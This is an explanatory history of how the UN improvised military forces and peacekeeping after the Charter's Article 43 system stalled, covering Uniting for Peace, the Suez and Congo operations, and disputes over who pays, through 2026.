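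Many governments may not want a stronger Council. The five permanent members already dominate it, and some states could see Article 43 as a token reform that gave the Council more soldiers while only appearing to make it more representative. A stronger Council might also limit governments' freedom to use force, because the right of self-defence gives way once the Council has taken the necessary measures, and a Council with forces available might take them more often.

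Contributors would also risk losing control of their troops, since Article 44 gives them a vote but no veto. Levin points out that an agreement could let a state opt out of deployments it found objectionable. That would make the agreements easier to sign, but the Council would again have to ask each government whether it was willing to fight.

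## How the UN improvised peacekeeping after the Charter system stalled

By 1950 the Security Council had no forces and little prospect of any. The Military Staff Committee had reported deadlock in July 1948, as a British minister later recalled in Parliament (Hansard, 1956). The Council was able to back the defence of South Korea in June 1950 only because the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings, and he returned in August. Western governments then turned to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto and where they could count on a large majority.

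### Uniting for Peace

The UN General Assembly responded with *Uniting for peace*, resolution 377 (V). It adopted the main part, 377 A, on 3 November 1950 by 52 votes to 5, with the Soviet Union and its allies against.

The procedure applies when the Council has failed to act "because of lack of unanimity of the permanent members" and there appears to be a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. These are the same three situations that allow the Council to act under Chapter VII.

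If the Assembly is not sitting, it can then meet in an emergency special session within 24 hours of a request from a majority of UN members or any nine of the Council's fifteen members (originally seven of eleven). Because any nine votes are enough, a permanent member that has just vetoed a draft cannot also stop the Council from sending the matter to the Assembly.

The Assembly considers the matter at once so that it can recommend collective measures to member states. It may recommend armed force only against a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and is limited to lesser measures when there is only a threat to the peace.

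Paragraph 8 addressed the lack of troops by recommending that each member keep within its national forces units "so trained, organized and equipped that they could promptly be made available" for UN service. Its aim was close to that of Article 43, but it required no treaty. Each government would release its units under its own constitutional processes and could still use them in self-defence, so members did not have to negotiate the right of recall, which had divided the permanent members in 1947.

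### The search for earmarked troops

The same resolution set up a Collective Measures Committee of fourteen states to study how the UN could organise joint action. The resolution's sponsors disagreed on how far the committee should go. In March 1951 a British diplomat, John Coulson, told the US State Department's Ward Allen that London did not want it to build the Assembly a complete security system parallel to the Charter's. According to Allen's *Memorandum of Conversation*, the British chiefs of staff were thinking of earmarking a brigade group and some ships, an offer that seemed small to Allen.

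In April 1951 the UN wrote to every member asking what units it had set aside. *Circular telegram* (Acheson, 1951), a message from the US Secretary of State to American embassies, reports that six had answered by late June. The United States, the United Kingdom, France and Canada pointed to their troops in Korea and to the defence of the North Atlantic area. Canada added that it did not plan to recruit further units specifically for the UN. India replied that its forces existed solely for internal defence and that it would take no steps. Pakistan could not specify any units while the Kashmir dispute lasted. Acheson asked the embassies to press for more replies and advised that governments unable to name units should at least answer in an affirmative tone. Thailand's answer, reproduced in the UN General Assembly's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1953), came more than two years after the letter.

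In its first report, the committee proposed that in any future operation the UN name a state or group of states as "executive military authority", to direct strategy and control the fighting. This generalised the arrangement in Korea, where the United States commanded. According to the United Nations' *Political and Security Questions*, the Soviet delegate objected that the Charter gave this task to the Military Staff Committee. He also blamed France, Britain and the United States for the lack of Article 43 agreements, saying they preferred to work through an Assembly they could control.

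Sweden's objection was harder to dismiss as a Cold War argument. The UN General Assembly's *First Committee 476th Meeting* (1952) records its delegate as saying that members must obey the Council's decisions but may decide for themselves whether to follow the Assembly's recommendations. He said the smaller states had accepted the Council's authority in 1945 on the understanding that the great powers would be united, since enforcement against any one of them would mean a major war. No state, he argued, would promise in advance to join measures "decided upon only by a majority". On this view, the veto protected small states as well as large ones, and bypassing it exposed them to greater risk. The British delegate supported the report because it rested on "voluntary responses to an emergency" and was not binding.

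The Assembly's members then loosened the text further. Under a Guatemalan amendment, adopted by 33 votes to 7 with 18 abstentions, each state would keep units for the UN only as far as it judged itself able. Egypt and other Middle Eastern states proposed that nothing in the resolution should permit measures in any state without its "free and express consent" (UN General Assembly, *First Committee 480th Meeting*, 1952). Egypt's immediate grievance was the British garrison on its soil. The sponsors accepted the point about consent.

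In 1954 the Assembly left the Collective Measures Committee on a stand-by basis. A decade later Landis (1965), in *Blue Bonnets for Doctor Bunche*, a study for the US Foreign Service Institute, found that six states planned to earmark troops: Canada, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. Together they intended to provide a little over 6,000 men, and each attached restrictions.

### The force for Suez

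On 29 October 1956 Israel invaded Egypt's Sinai peninsula. Britain and France, which had secretly planned the attack with Israel, issued an ultimatum and began bombing Egypt on 31 October. Both countries vetoed the Security Council drafts that called for an Israeli withdrawal. The Council then voted to call the General Assembly's first emergency special session under resolution 377 A. Britain and France voted against the motion, but it passed with the seven votes it needed.

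On 2 November the Assembly called for a ceasefire and withdrawal. Lester Pearson, Canada's foreign minister, abstained because the resolution did nothing to keep the peace afterwards, and he proposed a UN force to do so. According to Dorn (2025), Pearson had earlier chaired meetings on standby forces for Chapter VII enforcement, but governments never carried out the proposals. Dorn describes the peacekeeping that grew out of those efforts as "more accidental than pre-planned".

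Early on 4 November the Assembly adopted Pearson's resolution by 57 votes to none, with 19 abstentions. It gave Dag Hammarskjöld, the Secretary-General, 48 hours to submit a plan for a force that would be set up with the consent of the nations concerned. He had part of the plan ready within twelve hours. On 5 November the Assembly created a UN command under the Canadian general E. L. M. Burns, who already led the UN's truce observers in the region, and on 7 November it approved Hammarskjöld's full plan. The plan excluded troops from the permanent members of the Security Council. This prevented Britain and France, which had just attacked Egypt, from staying on as part of the UN force, and prevented the United States and the Soviet Union from sending troops in their place.

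Twenty-four states offered contingents and Hammarskjöld accepted ten: Brazil, Canada, Colombia, Denmark, Finland, India, Indonesia, Norway, Sweden and Yugoslavia. The first 45 soldiers, all Danes, landed near Ismailia on 15 November, eleven days after the Assembly asked for a plan. More than 6,000 troops followed. The planners improvised almost everything, including the headgear. According to Landis, they wanted light blue berets so that snipers could recognise UN soldiers, found none, failed to dye brown and green ones, and then painted a thousand American helmet liners blue.

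India had refused in 1951 to earmark any troops, yet in 1956 it was among the first to send them to the United Nations Emergency Force (UNEF). Earmarking therefore did little to speed up the force. Governments could see the crisis and the task, which did not involve fighting a war. Advance preparation would still have helped. Officers Landis interviewed in the six earmarking countries complained of last-minute assembly and unplanned operations in unfamiliar places.

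Egypt had to agree before any UN soldier entered, and it influenced which troops came. It objected that Canada's infantry battalion, the Queen's Own Rifles, could too easily be mistaken for British troops, and Canada sent support units instead. Hammarskjöld flew to Cairo and obtained an understanding that Egypt would be guided "in good faith" by its acceptance of the force, but the understanding did not specify how or when Egypt could end the force's stay. Israel never allowed the force on its side of the line.

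### Three rules and the objections of 1947

Hammarskjöld's plan and later practice produced three working rules: the parties must consent, peacekeepers must be impartial, and they may use force only in self-defence. Each rule removed an obstacle that had blocked Article 43. Roberts (1994), in *The Crisis in Peacekeeping*, stresses that UN officials saw the three as interlinked.

Peacekeeping forces came with the host's consent, so the host largely settled the questions of bases, stationing and withdrawal that had caused the quarrel of 1947. Governments contributing troops also had to consent. Each chose its operations one at a time and could bring its soldiers home, which met Sweden's objection to promising troops in advance.

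The 1947 dispute over equal contributions no longer mattered once UN forces were meant to be impartial, because a force that took no side was better off without soldiers from powers with interests in the conflict. According to Roberts, the UN mostly avoided troops from neighbouring states and from the permanent members, especially China and the two superpowers. There were exceptions, such as the British contingent in Cyprus from 1964, but none of the five permanent members contributed troops to the force in Egypt. Roberts also notes that UN forces sometimes lacked the authority and strength that a great power's presence could have given them.

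Because UNEF could use force only in self-defence, it could be small and lightly armed. At its peak it had less than half a division, far below even the smallest Western estimate of 1947, and it needed no bombers or carriers. It had no campaign to direct, so it did not need the Military Staff Committee either, and Hammarskjöld ran it through Burns. From 1973 the UN read self-defence more widely, to cover armed attempts to stop peacekeepers from carrying out their mandate. Marrack Goulding, a senior UN official whom Roberts quotes, said that commanders very rarely used this latitude. They depended on the parties' cooperation and were armed only for missions in which the parties kept their word.

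Under these rules, the UN was able to deploy troops because it gave up using them to defeat an aggressor, the purpose the drafters of Article 43 had intended.

### The expulsion of 1967

UNEF watched the frontier for ten years. In May 1967, as tension with Israel rose, Egypt moved its army into Sinai and asked the force to leave. U Thant, Hammarskjöld's successor, agreed on 18 May. Four days later Egypt announced it was closing the Strait of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Israel attacked on 5 June, while part of the force was still waiting to go home.

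Critics argued that U Thant should have taken the question to the Assembly or held Egypt to the understanding of 1956. In a private note that became public in 1967, Hammarskjöld had interpreted that understanding as a commitment by Egypt to keep the force until it had finished its task. U Thant answered that the note was not an agreement with Egypt and that the force could not stay without Egypt's consent. He also had a practical reason to withdraw it, since India and Yugoslavia, which supplied nearly half of the roughly 3,400 remaining soldiers, intended to withdraw theirs whatever he decided, and Egyptian troops were already moving into the UN's posts. When he suggested stationing the force on the Israeli side, Israel refused.

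Roberts writes that Egypt's expulsion of the force "cruelly exposed" the weakness of depending on the host's consent. The force probably could not have prevented a war that either government was determined to fight. It could have kept the armies apart and delayed the crisis, but Egypt had the right to remove it when it was needed most.

### How far the Assembly can go round the veto

In 1956 Britain and France could not use their Security Council vetoes to stop the General Assembly from meeting, condemning the attack on Egypt or creating a force. Their troops had left by late December, and American financial pressure on Britain did much to bring about the withdrawal.

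The limits of this procedure became clear in Hungary the same week. On 4 November Soviet troops moved to crush the Hungarian uprising, and the Soviet Union vetoed a draft resolution in the Security Council. The Council called a second emergency session of the General Assembly, which told the Soviet Union to withdraw. The Soviet Union ignored the demand, and no UN force went to Hungary. The procedure and the voters were the same as in the Suez crisis, but Egypt had wanted a UN force and the invaders had been under pressure to accept one, whereas the Soviet Union and the government it installed in Budapest did not want one.

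Legally, the General Assembly can recommend force but cannot order states to supply it or impose troops on a state that refuses them. In 1962, in a case about costs, the International Court of Justice accepted that the Assembly could set up the UN Emergency Force (UNEF) because it was not an enforcement action. The Assembly came closest to recommending war in February 1951, when it asked states to keep assisting the operation in Korea that the Security Council had already endorsed. Without Article 43 agreements, the Council also relies on volunteers for troops. However, it can make sanctions binding and authorise force against a government's will, which gives the volunteers firmer legal ground. Any permanent member can still veto these measures.

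States on both sides of the Cold War used the Uniting for Peace procedure, created by resolution 377, to put pressure on opponents. According to Security Council Report's *Security Council Deadlocks and Uniting for Peace*, the Soviet Union, which had voted against the procedure in 1950, was the first to obtain a session through the Assembly's members instead of the Council. The Assembly can also speak without using the procedure. United Nations University's *General Assembly Responses to Conflict and Crisis Situations* (2026) examined 46 cases, 34 of which followed a veto or what the study counts as one. The Assembly used emergency sessions connected to resolution 377 in only 18.

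After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Security Council called an emergency session of the General Assembly on 27 February 2022, its first such call since 1982. Russia voted against the call but could not veto it. On 2 March the Assembly voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia withdraw, but Russia did not comply. That April the Assembly decided to hold a debate whenever a permanent member casts a veto. According to a United Nations account of the discussion, Sweden, speaking for the Nordic countries, pointed out that the veto had blocked the Council 17 times in five years, while France warned that the Assembly could not become a judge of the Council.

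The General Assembly responded to the war in Gaza through an emergency session that had been open since 1997. In December 2023, days after an American veto, it demanded a ceasefire by 153 votes to 10, but the fighting continued. The Assembly did not call for troops in Gaza or Ukraine. The governments that armed Ukraine decided to do so themselves, relying on the right of collective self-defence.

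## The Congo operation of 1960–1964 and the reaction against it

In July 1960 the UN sent troops to the Congo under much the same rules it had used at Suez. Within eighteen months they were attacking a breakaway province with jet fighters and light bombers. This was the closest the UN has come to having an army that it directed itself, and several governments then set out to prevent any Secretary-General from running another such operation.

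### From assistance to war in Katanga

The Congo, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, became independent from Belgium on 30 June 1960. Its army of 25,000 mutinied within days, and soldiers plundered European property and killed Belgians and Congolese. Belgium sent troops without the new government's agreement. On 11 July Moïse Tshombé, the leader of mineral-rich Katanga, declared the province independent with the support of powerful Belgian interests, especially the mining company Union Minière. The next day the Congolese government asked the UN for military help.

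Hammarskjöld called the Security Council together on his own initiative, as Article 99 of the Charter allows. On 14 July the Council adopted resolution 143 by 8 votes to none, with the United States and the Soviet Union in favour. The Council called on Belgium to withdraw its troops and authorised military assistance to the Congolese government until the country's own forces could do their work. The first contingents began to arrive in less than 48 hours (United Nations, 2001), and American transport aircraft moved 9,000 troops in about two weeks (Dorn, *Peacekeepers in Combat*, 2014).

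The Council had not mentioned Katanga. Patrice Lumumba, the prime minister, wanted the UN to subdue the province, and Hammarskjöld refused. On 9 August the Council allowed the force to enter Katanga but barred it from influencing the outcome of any internal conflict. Lumumba then accepted Soviet aircraft and lorries for his own offensive. President Joseph Kasavubu dismissed him in September, and in January 1961 his enemies in Katanga murdered him.

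The murder, and the threat of Soviet intervention that followed, moved the Council to go further. In resolution 161 of 21 February 1961 it urged the UN to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent civil war, including "the use of force, if necessary, in the last resort". It also called for the withdrawal of foreign soldiers, mercenaries and political advisers, but did not say how much force UN troops could use to remove them.

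On 28 August UN troops began rounding up mercenaries in Katanga. In September a second round-up, Operation Morthor (Hindi for "smash"), turned into open warfare. Dorn writes that Morthor violated Hammarskjöld's explicit directions. Conor Cruise O'Brien, the Irish diplomat who represented the UN in Katanga, said he had acted on instructions from the headquarters of the Congo operation. Hammarskjöld was travelling to the Congo when the fighting began, so he had very loose control of it at best.

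The offensive went badly. Katanga's one working combat aircraft, a French-built jet trainer flown by a Belgian mercenary, paralysed the UN's supply flights and helped force a company of Irish soldiers to surrender. On the night of 17 September Hammarskjöld flew to meet Tshombé and negotiate a ceasefire. He died when his aircraft crashed near Ndola, in what is now Zambia. A UN commission thought pilot error was the probable cause, though nobody has established it with certainty.

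On 24 November 1961 the Council adopted resolution 169, which condemned the secession and authorised "the requisite measure of force" to arrest, detain and deport foreign military personnel and mercenaries. The Council still did not expressly order the force to conquer Katanga. The UN justified its later offensives by citing both its powers to expel mercenaries and prevent civil war and its right to defend itself and move freely. U Thant, the new Secretary-General, interpreted these powers more boldly than Hammarskjöld had.

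### An air force on loan

In October 1961 Sweden sent the operation five fighters, Ethiopia sent four, and India sent four light bombers. The mission's staff called this force the first "UN Air Force". In December the aircraft attacked Katangan airfields, a military train and an army camp. Dorn calls the Congo mission the only UN peace operation to have used bombers.

The governments that supplied the aircraft and weapons could still limit what the force did. Britain stalled for weeks before agreeing to provide 24 bombs for the Indian aircraft, and then only for use against airfields and aircraft on the ground. In 1962 Ethiopia abruptly took its fighters home after losing one in an accident, and India recalled its bombers to fight in a border war with China. President Kennedy had offered eight American fighters if nobody else would provide any, but U Thant turned them down to keep the superpowers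 out of the fighting.

Meanwhile Tshombé was buying aircraft abroad and hiring pilots. In October 1962 the UN commander reported that his force had fourteen combat aircraft and no bombs, and that Katanga had two dozen aircraft, with more on the way. Sweden sent reinforcements. At the end of December, after Katangan troops fired on UN positions, Swedish jets destroyed most of Katanga's aircraft on the ground and UN troops advanced across the province. Indian units took the mining town of Jadotville before UN headquarters had approved it, and U Thant sent his deputy Ralph Bunche to find out why. Tshombé gave up the secession in January 1963.

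The United Nations (2001) gives the force's peak strength as 19,828, in July 1961, and lists thirty contributing countries. By the time the last troops left on 30 June 1964, 245 soldiers and five international civilian staff had died, a count that excludes the Congolese dead.

### How the Secretary-General came to direct a war

The Charter gives the Secretary-General no power to decide on the use of force. Article 98 requires him to carry out the tasks that the Security Council and the General Assembly entrust to him, and in the Congo they gave him broad responsibilities with few instructions. In July 1960 the Council's members agreed that Belgian troops should leave, but a clearer mandate would have required them to settle who should govern the Congo, and they could not agree on that.

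In August Hammarskjöld published his reading of the Council's instructions, under which UN troops could not help the government subdue Katanga. When Lumumba disputed this, Hammarskjöld went to the Council, which debated the question on 21 August and adjourned without a vote. He took this as approval. In September the Soviet Union vetoed a new draft resolution, so the Council called an emergency session of the Assembly, which backed Hammarskjöld by 70 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. Both bodies tried again in December, but neither could agree on a text. He therefore ran the operation without new instructions until 21 February. He relied on a small circle of advisers, several of them American, and on a committee of troop contributors whose advice he did not have to follow.

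Hammarskjöld defended this in a lecture at Oxford in May 1961. He said that a Secretary-General could not refuse to carry out a mandate just because governments disagreed about what it meant. The Secretary-General had to interpret it, using the Charter's principles, legal opinion and earlier decisions, and could do so impartially even though the result would always displease somebody. If he stopped whenever an issue became controversial, the UN would fail where governments had asked it to act. Hammarskjöld's supporters added that he had kept asking the Council for clearer orders, and that without a UN force the United States and the Soviet Union might have fought over the Congo directly.

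The argument is convincing about why somebody had to decide but weaker on impartiality, because in the Congo even refusing to take sides helped one of them. When Kasavubu and Lumumba dismissed each other in September 1960, Andrew Cordier, the American temporarily in charge of the operation, closed the airports and the capital's radio station to keep the peace. This hurt Lumumba far more, because he needed aircraft to bring in loyal troops, while Kasavubu could broadcast from Brazzaville, across the river. UN soldiers guarded Lumumba's house that autumn, but when he slipped away and government troops caught him, UN commanders did not rescue him. Hammarskjöld answered that he had no mandate to free a politician by force.

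### The reaction

**The Soviet three-man plan.** On 23 September 1960 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed to the General Assembly replacing the Secretary-General with three people, one each from the Western, socialist and neutral states. The press called the plan the *troika*, after the Russian three-horse carriage. Since the three would have had to agree, the Soviet Union would have gained a veto over the daily running of the UN, including orders to troops. Khrushchev argued that there were neutral countries but no neutral men. If he was right, no Secretary-General could be impartial, as Hammarskjöld's defence required.

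Hammarskjöld refused to resign, saying that the smaller states needed the UN's protection more than the great powers did. Most of them evidently agreed, since the Soviet plan to replace him with three heads would have paralysed an office they found useful. The plan would also have required an amendment to the Charter, which the Western permanent members could block. Ghana's president, Kwame Nkrumah, suggested three deputies under one Secretary-General instead. After Hammarskjöld's death the Soviet Union dropped the plan and in November 1961 accepted U Thant, a Burmese diplomat, who promised to consult a group of senior advisers.

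The Soviet Union and France refused to pay their shares of the operation's $400.1 million cost, and by 1964 the dispute had brought the General Assembly almost to a standstill.

After Lumumba's arrest in December 1960, Guinea, Indonesia, Morocco and the United Arab Republic (then the union of Egypt and Syria) announced that they would withdraw their contingents. The force shrank by several thousand men just as the risk of civil war was growing, and Hammarskjöld could only ask the governments to reconsider. India filled the gap in the spring of 1961 with a combat brigade of nearly 5,000, which it agreed to send because of the stronger resolution passed in February. Contributing governments could therefore shape the operation by deciding when to send or withdraw their troops.

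African states had supplied many of the first troops and wanted the UN to succeed, but they disagreed about whom it should support. A group that included Ghana, Guinea, Mali, Morocco and the United Arab Republic met at Casablanca in January 1961 and backed Lumumba's side. Most of the former French colonies favoured Kasavubu. In November 1960 the General Assembly had voted to seat Kasavubu's delegation by 53 votes to 24, with 19 abstentions, so the UN had in effect chosen a government over the objections of states whose troops it was using. Nkrumah was among the strongest critics, but he kept Ghana's soldiers in the Congo because he thought Lumumba's supporters would be worse off if the UN left.

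### Tighter control after 1964

Roberts judges that the operation succeeded "but at a huge price". The Congo remained a single country, but governments became much more careful about what they let a Secretary-General do.

The reaction against the Congo operation was visible before its last troops had left. When the Council sent a force to Cyprus in March 1964, it limited the operation to three months unless it was renewed. U Thant had to consult Cyprus, Greece, Turkey and Britain on the force's size and composition. Even so, France and the Soviet Union abstained on the paragraph that let him choose the commander. The force could shoot only in self-defence and was funded by voluntary contributions.

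In February 1965 the General Assembly created the 33-member Special Committee on Peacekeeping Operations to review all aspects of peacekeeping, including who should pay for it. The Soviet Union argued there that the Security Council should decide all important matters, from the size of a force to the choice of its commander. The United States and its allies wanted to leave daily direction to the Secretary-General. The committee met for years without agreeing on a full set of guidelines.

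The UN reached a practical compromise in 1973, when it sent a second force to Sinai. The Secretary-General would command the force under the Council's authority and refer to the Council any matter that might affect the force's nature or effectiveness. If this rule had applied in the Congo, Hammarskjöld would have had to bring each change of purpose back to the Council, though a split Council might still have given him no answer. The UN did not send another armed force to sub-Saharan Africa until it went to Namibia in 1989.

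### The Force Intervention Brigade

Half a century later, the Council again authorised offensive combat in the Congo. In November 2012 M23 rebels, supported by neighbouring Rwanda, took the eastern city of Goma while UN peacekeepers stood by. In March 2013 the Council added a Force Intervention Brigade to its existing mission, MONUSCO. The brigade had about 3,000 soldiers from South Africa, Tanzania and Malawi, in three infantry battalions with artillery, special forces and reconnaissance units. Its task was to "neutralise" armed groups, alone or with the Congolese army.

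In 2013 the Council specified the brigade's task, units and place under MONUSCO's force commander, whereas in 1960 it had left Hammarskjöld to work out whom to fight and how. The Council had to renew the brigade's mandate every year, and it described the brigade as an exception that set no precedent. The Congolese government wanted the brigade, and no permanent member objected.

The early results were good. M23 gave up in November 2013 after a joint offensive by the Congolese army and the brigade. More than a decade later, a rebel representative named Bisimwa acknowledged to the Mail & Guardian that the brigade had driven M23 into exile. Western pressure on Rwanda to stop helping the rebels also contributed, so the victory is not clear evidence of what UN troops can do alone.

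The brigade did not repeat that success against other groups. In 2015 a planned offensive against the FDLR, a Rwandan Hutu rebel group, fell through when the UN refused to work with two Congolese generals it suspected of abuses. Tanzania and South Africa had little enthusiasm for fighting the FDLR anyway. In December 2017 the Allied Democratic Forces, an Islamist group, killed at least fourteen Tanzanian peacekeepers at one base. Daily Friend's *South Africa's long war in the DRC is ending* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that military force increasingly replaced political progress. M23 resumed fighting in late 2021 and captured Goma in January 2025. It still held the city in June 2026, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

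The brigade has kept its powers on paper. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2808 (2025)* (2025), adopted unanimously in December 2025, still provides for "targeted offensive operations" by the brigade. The resolution also authorises MONUSCO to help monitor a ceasefire between the government and M23, a role that depends on the rebels' cooperation and is hard to combine with attacking them. In the same text, the Council complained of refusals to obey orders and of contingents declining to take part in tasks.

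The mission that the brigade belongs to has shrunk. In March 2026 the United Nations (2026) reported that the mission had 7,879 of its 11,500 authorised troops, after a cash shortage forced it to send 1,550 soldiers home. M23 restricted the mission's movements in the areas the group held, and the mission had closed two bases near Goma.

The brigade is also losing South Africa, one of its three founding contributors. South Africa had 1,371 soldiers in the brigade in 2017, according to SAnews' *President extends employment of SANDF members in DRC* (2017). Janes reports that by 2026 the country had about 700 in the whole mission, including an infantry battalion that served with the brigade from a base near Beni. On 12 January President Cyril Ramaphosa told Guterres that South Africa would withdraw them all. The Presidency of South Africa's *South Africa withdraws troop contribution to MONUSCO*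 describes this as a unilateral decision, and the UN could only arrange an orderly departure. The brigade's mandate runs until 20 December 2026.

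## Who pays, and how major contributors limit UN operations

In 1947 the Military Staff Committee made no recommendation on who would pay for a UN force. Under Article 17 of the Charter, members bear the organisation's expenses "as apportioned by the General Assembly", but the article does not specifically mention the cost of armed operations. In the 1960s, when members were billed for the UN operations in Egypt and the Congo, governments disputed whether the article covered them. Since 2025, members' unpaid contributions have forced the UN to send thousands of peacekeepers home.

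### From a mandate to a paid soldier

The Security Council starts a mission by passing a resolution that sets its tasks and maximum number of troops. The Secretary-General's staff then draft a budget, a committee of financial experts examines it, and the General Assembly's Fifth Committee, on which every member state sits, negotiates the final figure. Most missions have their own account and a budget that runs for a year from 1 July. The total for 2026/27 is $5.1 billion, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves Landmark Decision to Ease UN’s Chronic Liquidity Crisis*.

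Members must pay their share of a budget even if they voted against it. In June 2026 the committee approved $446.4 million for the UN force in Lebanon by 139 votes to 4. The United States and Israel voted against it, after objecting to paragraphs on the $1.1 million that the UN wants Israel to pay for shelling a UN compound in 1996. The American share of that budget is about $117 million.

The Assembly sets the rate each member pays every three years. It starts from the member's share of world income, lowers it for poor and indebted countries, and applies a maximum of 22 per cent and a minimum of 0.001 per cent. These rates apply to the regular budget, which covers the UN's everyday running costs. For peacekeeping, the Assembly adjusts the rates, as it first did for the Sinai force of 1973. Poorer countries receive discounts of up to 90 per cent, and the five permanent members make up the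 difference. This surcharge currently raises each permanent member's rate by about 19 per cent.

| Member | Share of regular budget | Share of peacekeeping | Approximate bill on $5.1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22% | 26.15% | $1,334 million |
| China | 20% | 23.8% | $1,213 million |
| Japan | 6.9% | 6.9% | $352 million |
| A least developed country at the minimum rate | 0.001% | 0.0001% | $5,100 |

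The usual justification for the surcharge is the permanent members' special responsibility for peace. Each of them can also veto a Council operation, so none pays the surcharge for one it voted against.

Members should pay within 30 days of receiving an invoice, but many pay late or only in part. An old accounting rule made the resulting cash shortage worse. If the Assembly approved $100 million for a mission but members paid only $80 million, the mission spent $80 million. The UN had to treat the missing $20 million as unspent and credit it against members' next bills, including those of members that had never paid. The mission then began the next year short of cash again.

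In June 2026 the Assembly agreed to return unspent money only if the UN had collected it. The four-year trial starts in July 2027. The UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said in Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026) that without the change, the UN would have had to give up about $900 million of peacekeeping funds that month.

The Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* explains that governments pay their own peacekeepers. The UN then reimburses them at a flat monthly rate for each person. The rate set in 2022 was $1,448, or about $14.8 million a year for a battalion of 850. The Assembly has since approved a new single rate. The UN also pays for the use of vehicles, weapons and other equipment that contingents bring. These payments cover much of the cost for some poorer armies but only a fraction for rich ones.

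When the UN runs short of cash, it delays these payments, so the countries that supply the soldiers in effect lend it the money that other members owe it.

### The Certain Expenses opinion

The UN charged all its members for its forces in Egypt and the Congo. The Soviet Union and its allies refused to pay for either force, France refused to pay for the one in the Congo, and several Arab states refused to pay for the one in Egypt. In December 1961 the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, whether the money it had authorised for the two operations counted as "expenses of the Organization" under Article 17 of the UN Charter. If so, the Assembly could oblige every member to pay a share. France had wanted the Assembly to ask whether the spending decisions complied with the Charter. The Assembly rejected that wording, but the Court considered the question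 where it needed to.

On 20 July 1962 the Court answered yes by nine votes to five, in an opinion known as *Certain Expenses of the United Nations*. The debtors had argued that "expenses" meant ordinary administrative costs. The Court found no such limit in the text and noted that the Assembly had included peace and security items in its annual budgets from the start.

The debtors also argued that only the Council could act on peace and security, which would have made the Assembly's force in Egypt unlawful. The Court replied that the Charter gives the Council "primary", not exclusive, responsibility. Only the Council can order coercive action, but the force in Egypt was deployed with consent. The Council had authorised the Congo operation and repeatedly confirmed it, and the Court held that it was not enforcement action against a state.

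The Court then presumed that an operation serving one of the UN's stated purposes was within the UN's powers. Even if the wrong UN body had ordered the operation, the UN could still have to pay for it, much as a company may have to honour a contract that its agent had no authority to sign.

The debtors' last argument was that the Charter allowed the UN to finance military operations only through Article 43 agreements, so without agreements members had no duty to pay. The Court answered that such agreements might well settle who paid, but that the Council could act without them. The Charter had not, it said, left the Council "impotent in the face of an emergency situation" when no agreements existed. The Court added that the Council must be able to police a situation without taking enforcement action against a state.

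The Court's opinion gave the improvised system of peacekeeping a firm legal basis. It did less for enforcement, because the Court never decided whether the Council could require members to pay for a war against a state or supply troops for one. Its finding that the Congo operation was not enforcement also looks strained. UN aircraft had already bombed Katanga's airfields when the Court ruled, and the finding depends heavily on Katanga not being a state.

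The Court's president, Bohdan Winiarski of Poland, was among the five dissenters. He argued that a good purpose could not give a UN body powers that the Charter did not, and that the drafters had chosen to give up useful action rather than upset the balance between the Council and the Assembly. The Soviet Union took much the same view. In December 1962 the Assembly accepted the majority's opinion by 76 votes to 17. But an advisory opinion does not bind states, and the Soviet Union and France still refused to pay.

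### The Article 19 crisis

The Charter's only penalty for unpaid contributions is in Article 19. A member whose arrears reach the amount of its contributions for the previous two full years "shall have no vote" in the General Assembly, unless the Assembly is satisfied that the cause was beyond the member's control. By 1964 the Soviet Union had passed that threshold, and France was due to pass it on 1 January 1965. The United States insisted that the loss of the vote was automatic. Soviet officials indicated that their country might leave the UN.

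Members put off the Assembly's 1964 session from September to December, hoping for a settlement. When none came, they agreed to take up only business they could finish without voting, to avoid deciding whether the Soviet Union had a vote. To fill seats on the Security Council, delegates privately told the Assembly's president, Alex Quaison-Sackey of Ghana, whom they preferred, and the Assembly then approved the result without objection. In February 1965 Albania demanded a return to normal voting. The Assembly rejected this by 97 votes to 2, and the United States did not object to that one vote because it treated it as procedural.

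In August 1965 the United States ambassador, Arthur Goldberg, conceded that the Assembly would not apply Article 19, and added that his country reserved the same freedom to refuse payment if it had "strong and compelling reasons". On 1 September the Assembly agreed not to raise Article 19 over the Egypt and Congo costs and to cover the shortfall with voluntary contributions.

Most members evidently cared more about keeping the Soviet Union in the UN than about collecting its debt. Their choice was reasonable in the middle of the Cold War, but it showed that a great power could refuse to pay for an operation it disliked without penalty. Weaker states still lose their votes under the rule, as Iran, Venezuela and others did in January 2022. Even if the Assembly enforced the rule against a permanent member, that member would keep its seat and veto in the Security Council.

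### The American cap

The United States later used the freedom Goldberg had reserved. In 1994, when the US share of peacekeeping costs was above 30 per cent, Congress capped US payments at 25 per cent, starting in October 1995. The UN kept billing at its own rate, and the unpaid difference became US debt to the organization.

A 1999 law, known as Helms-Biden after its Senate sponsors, offered to pay $926 million of American arrears in stages if the UN met certain conditions, including lower American rates. In December 2000 the Assembly cut the American share of the regular budget from 25 to 22 per cent and began to lower its peacekeeping share. The broadcaster Ted Turner gave $34 million to cover part of the resulting shortfall for a year. By withholding payment, the United States had therefore obtained lower rates.

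The US share of peacekeeping costs never fell to 25 per cent. Congress relaxed the cap in most years until 2016, but not afterwards. In 2022 President Biden asked Congress for $620 million to pay debts that the cap had created between 2017 and 2020, and $110.3 million for the 2021–2022 peacekeeping year (Congressional Research Service, *United Nations Issues*, 2022), but Congress kept the cap.

With the current rate and budget, the annual gap is easy to work out:

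- The UN bills the United States for 26.15 per cent of $5.1 billion, which is $1,333.7 million.
- The cap allows it to pay 25 per cent, which is $1,275 million.
- The remaining $58.7 million becomes arrears.

If the rate and the budget stayed the same for five years, the debt would grow by $293 million, even if the United States paid the full amount its own law allowed. From 2017 to 2020, the gap averaged about $155 million a year because the American rate and the total budget were both higher.

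The United States owed $2.95 billion for peacekeeping on 30 September 2026, according to Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026), which attributes the build-up to the cap on US payments. The cap can explain only part of the debt, because at the present rate it would take fifty years to create one that large. A year in which the United States paid nothing would add $1.33 billion, as much as the cap adds in nearly 23 years, and it paid nothing in 2025.

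### The funding crisis of 2025–2026
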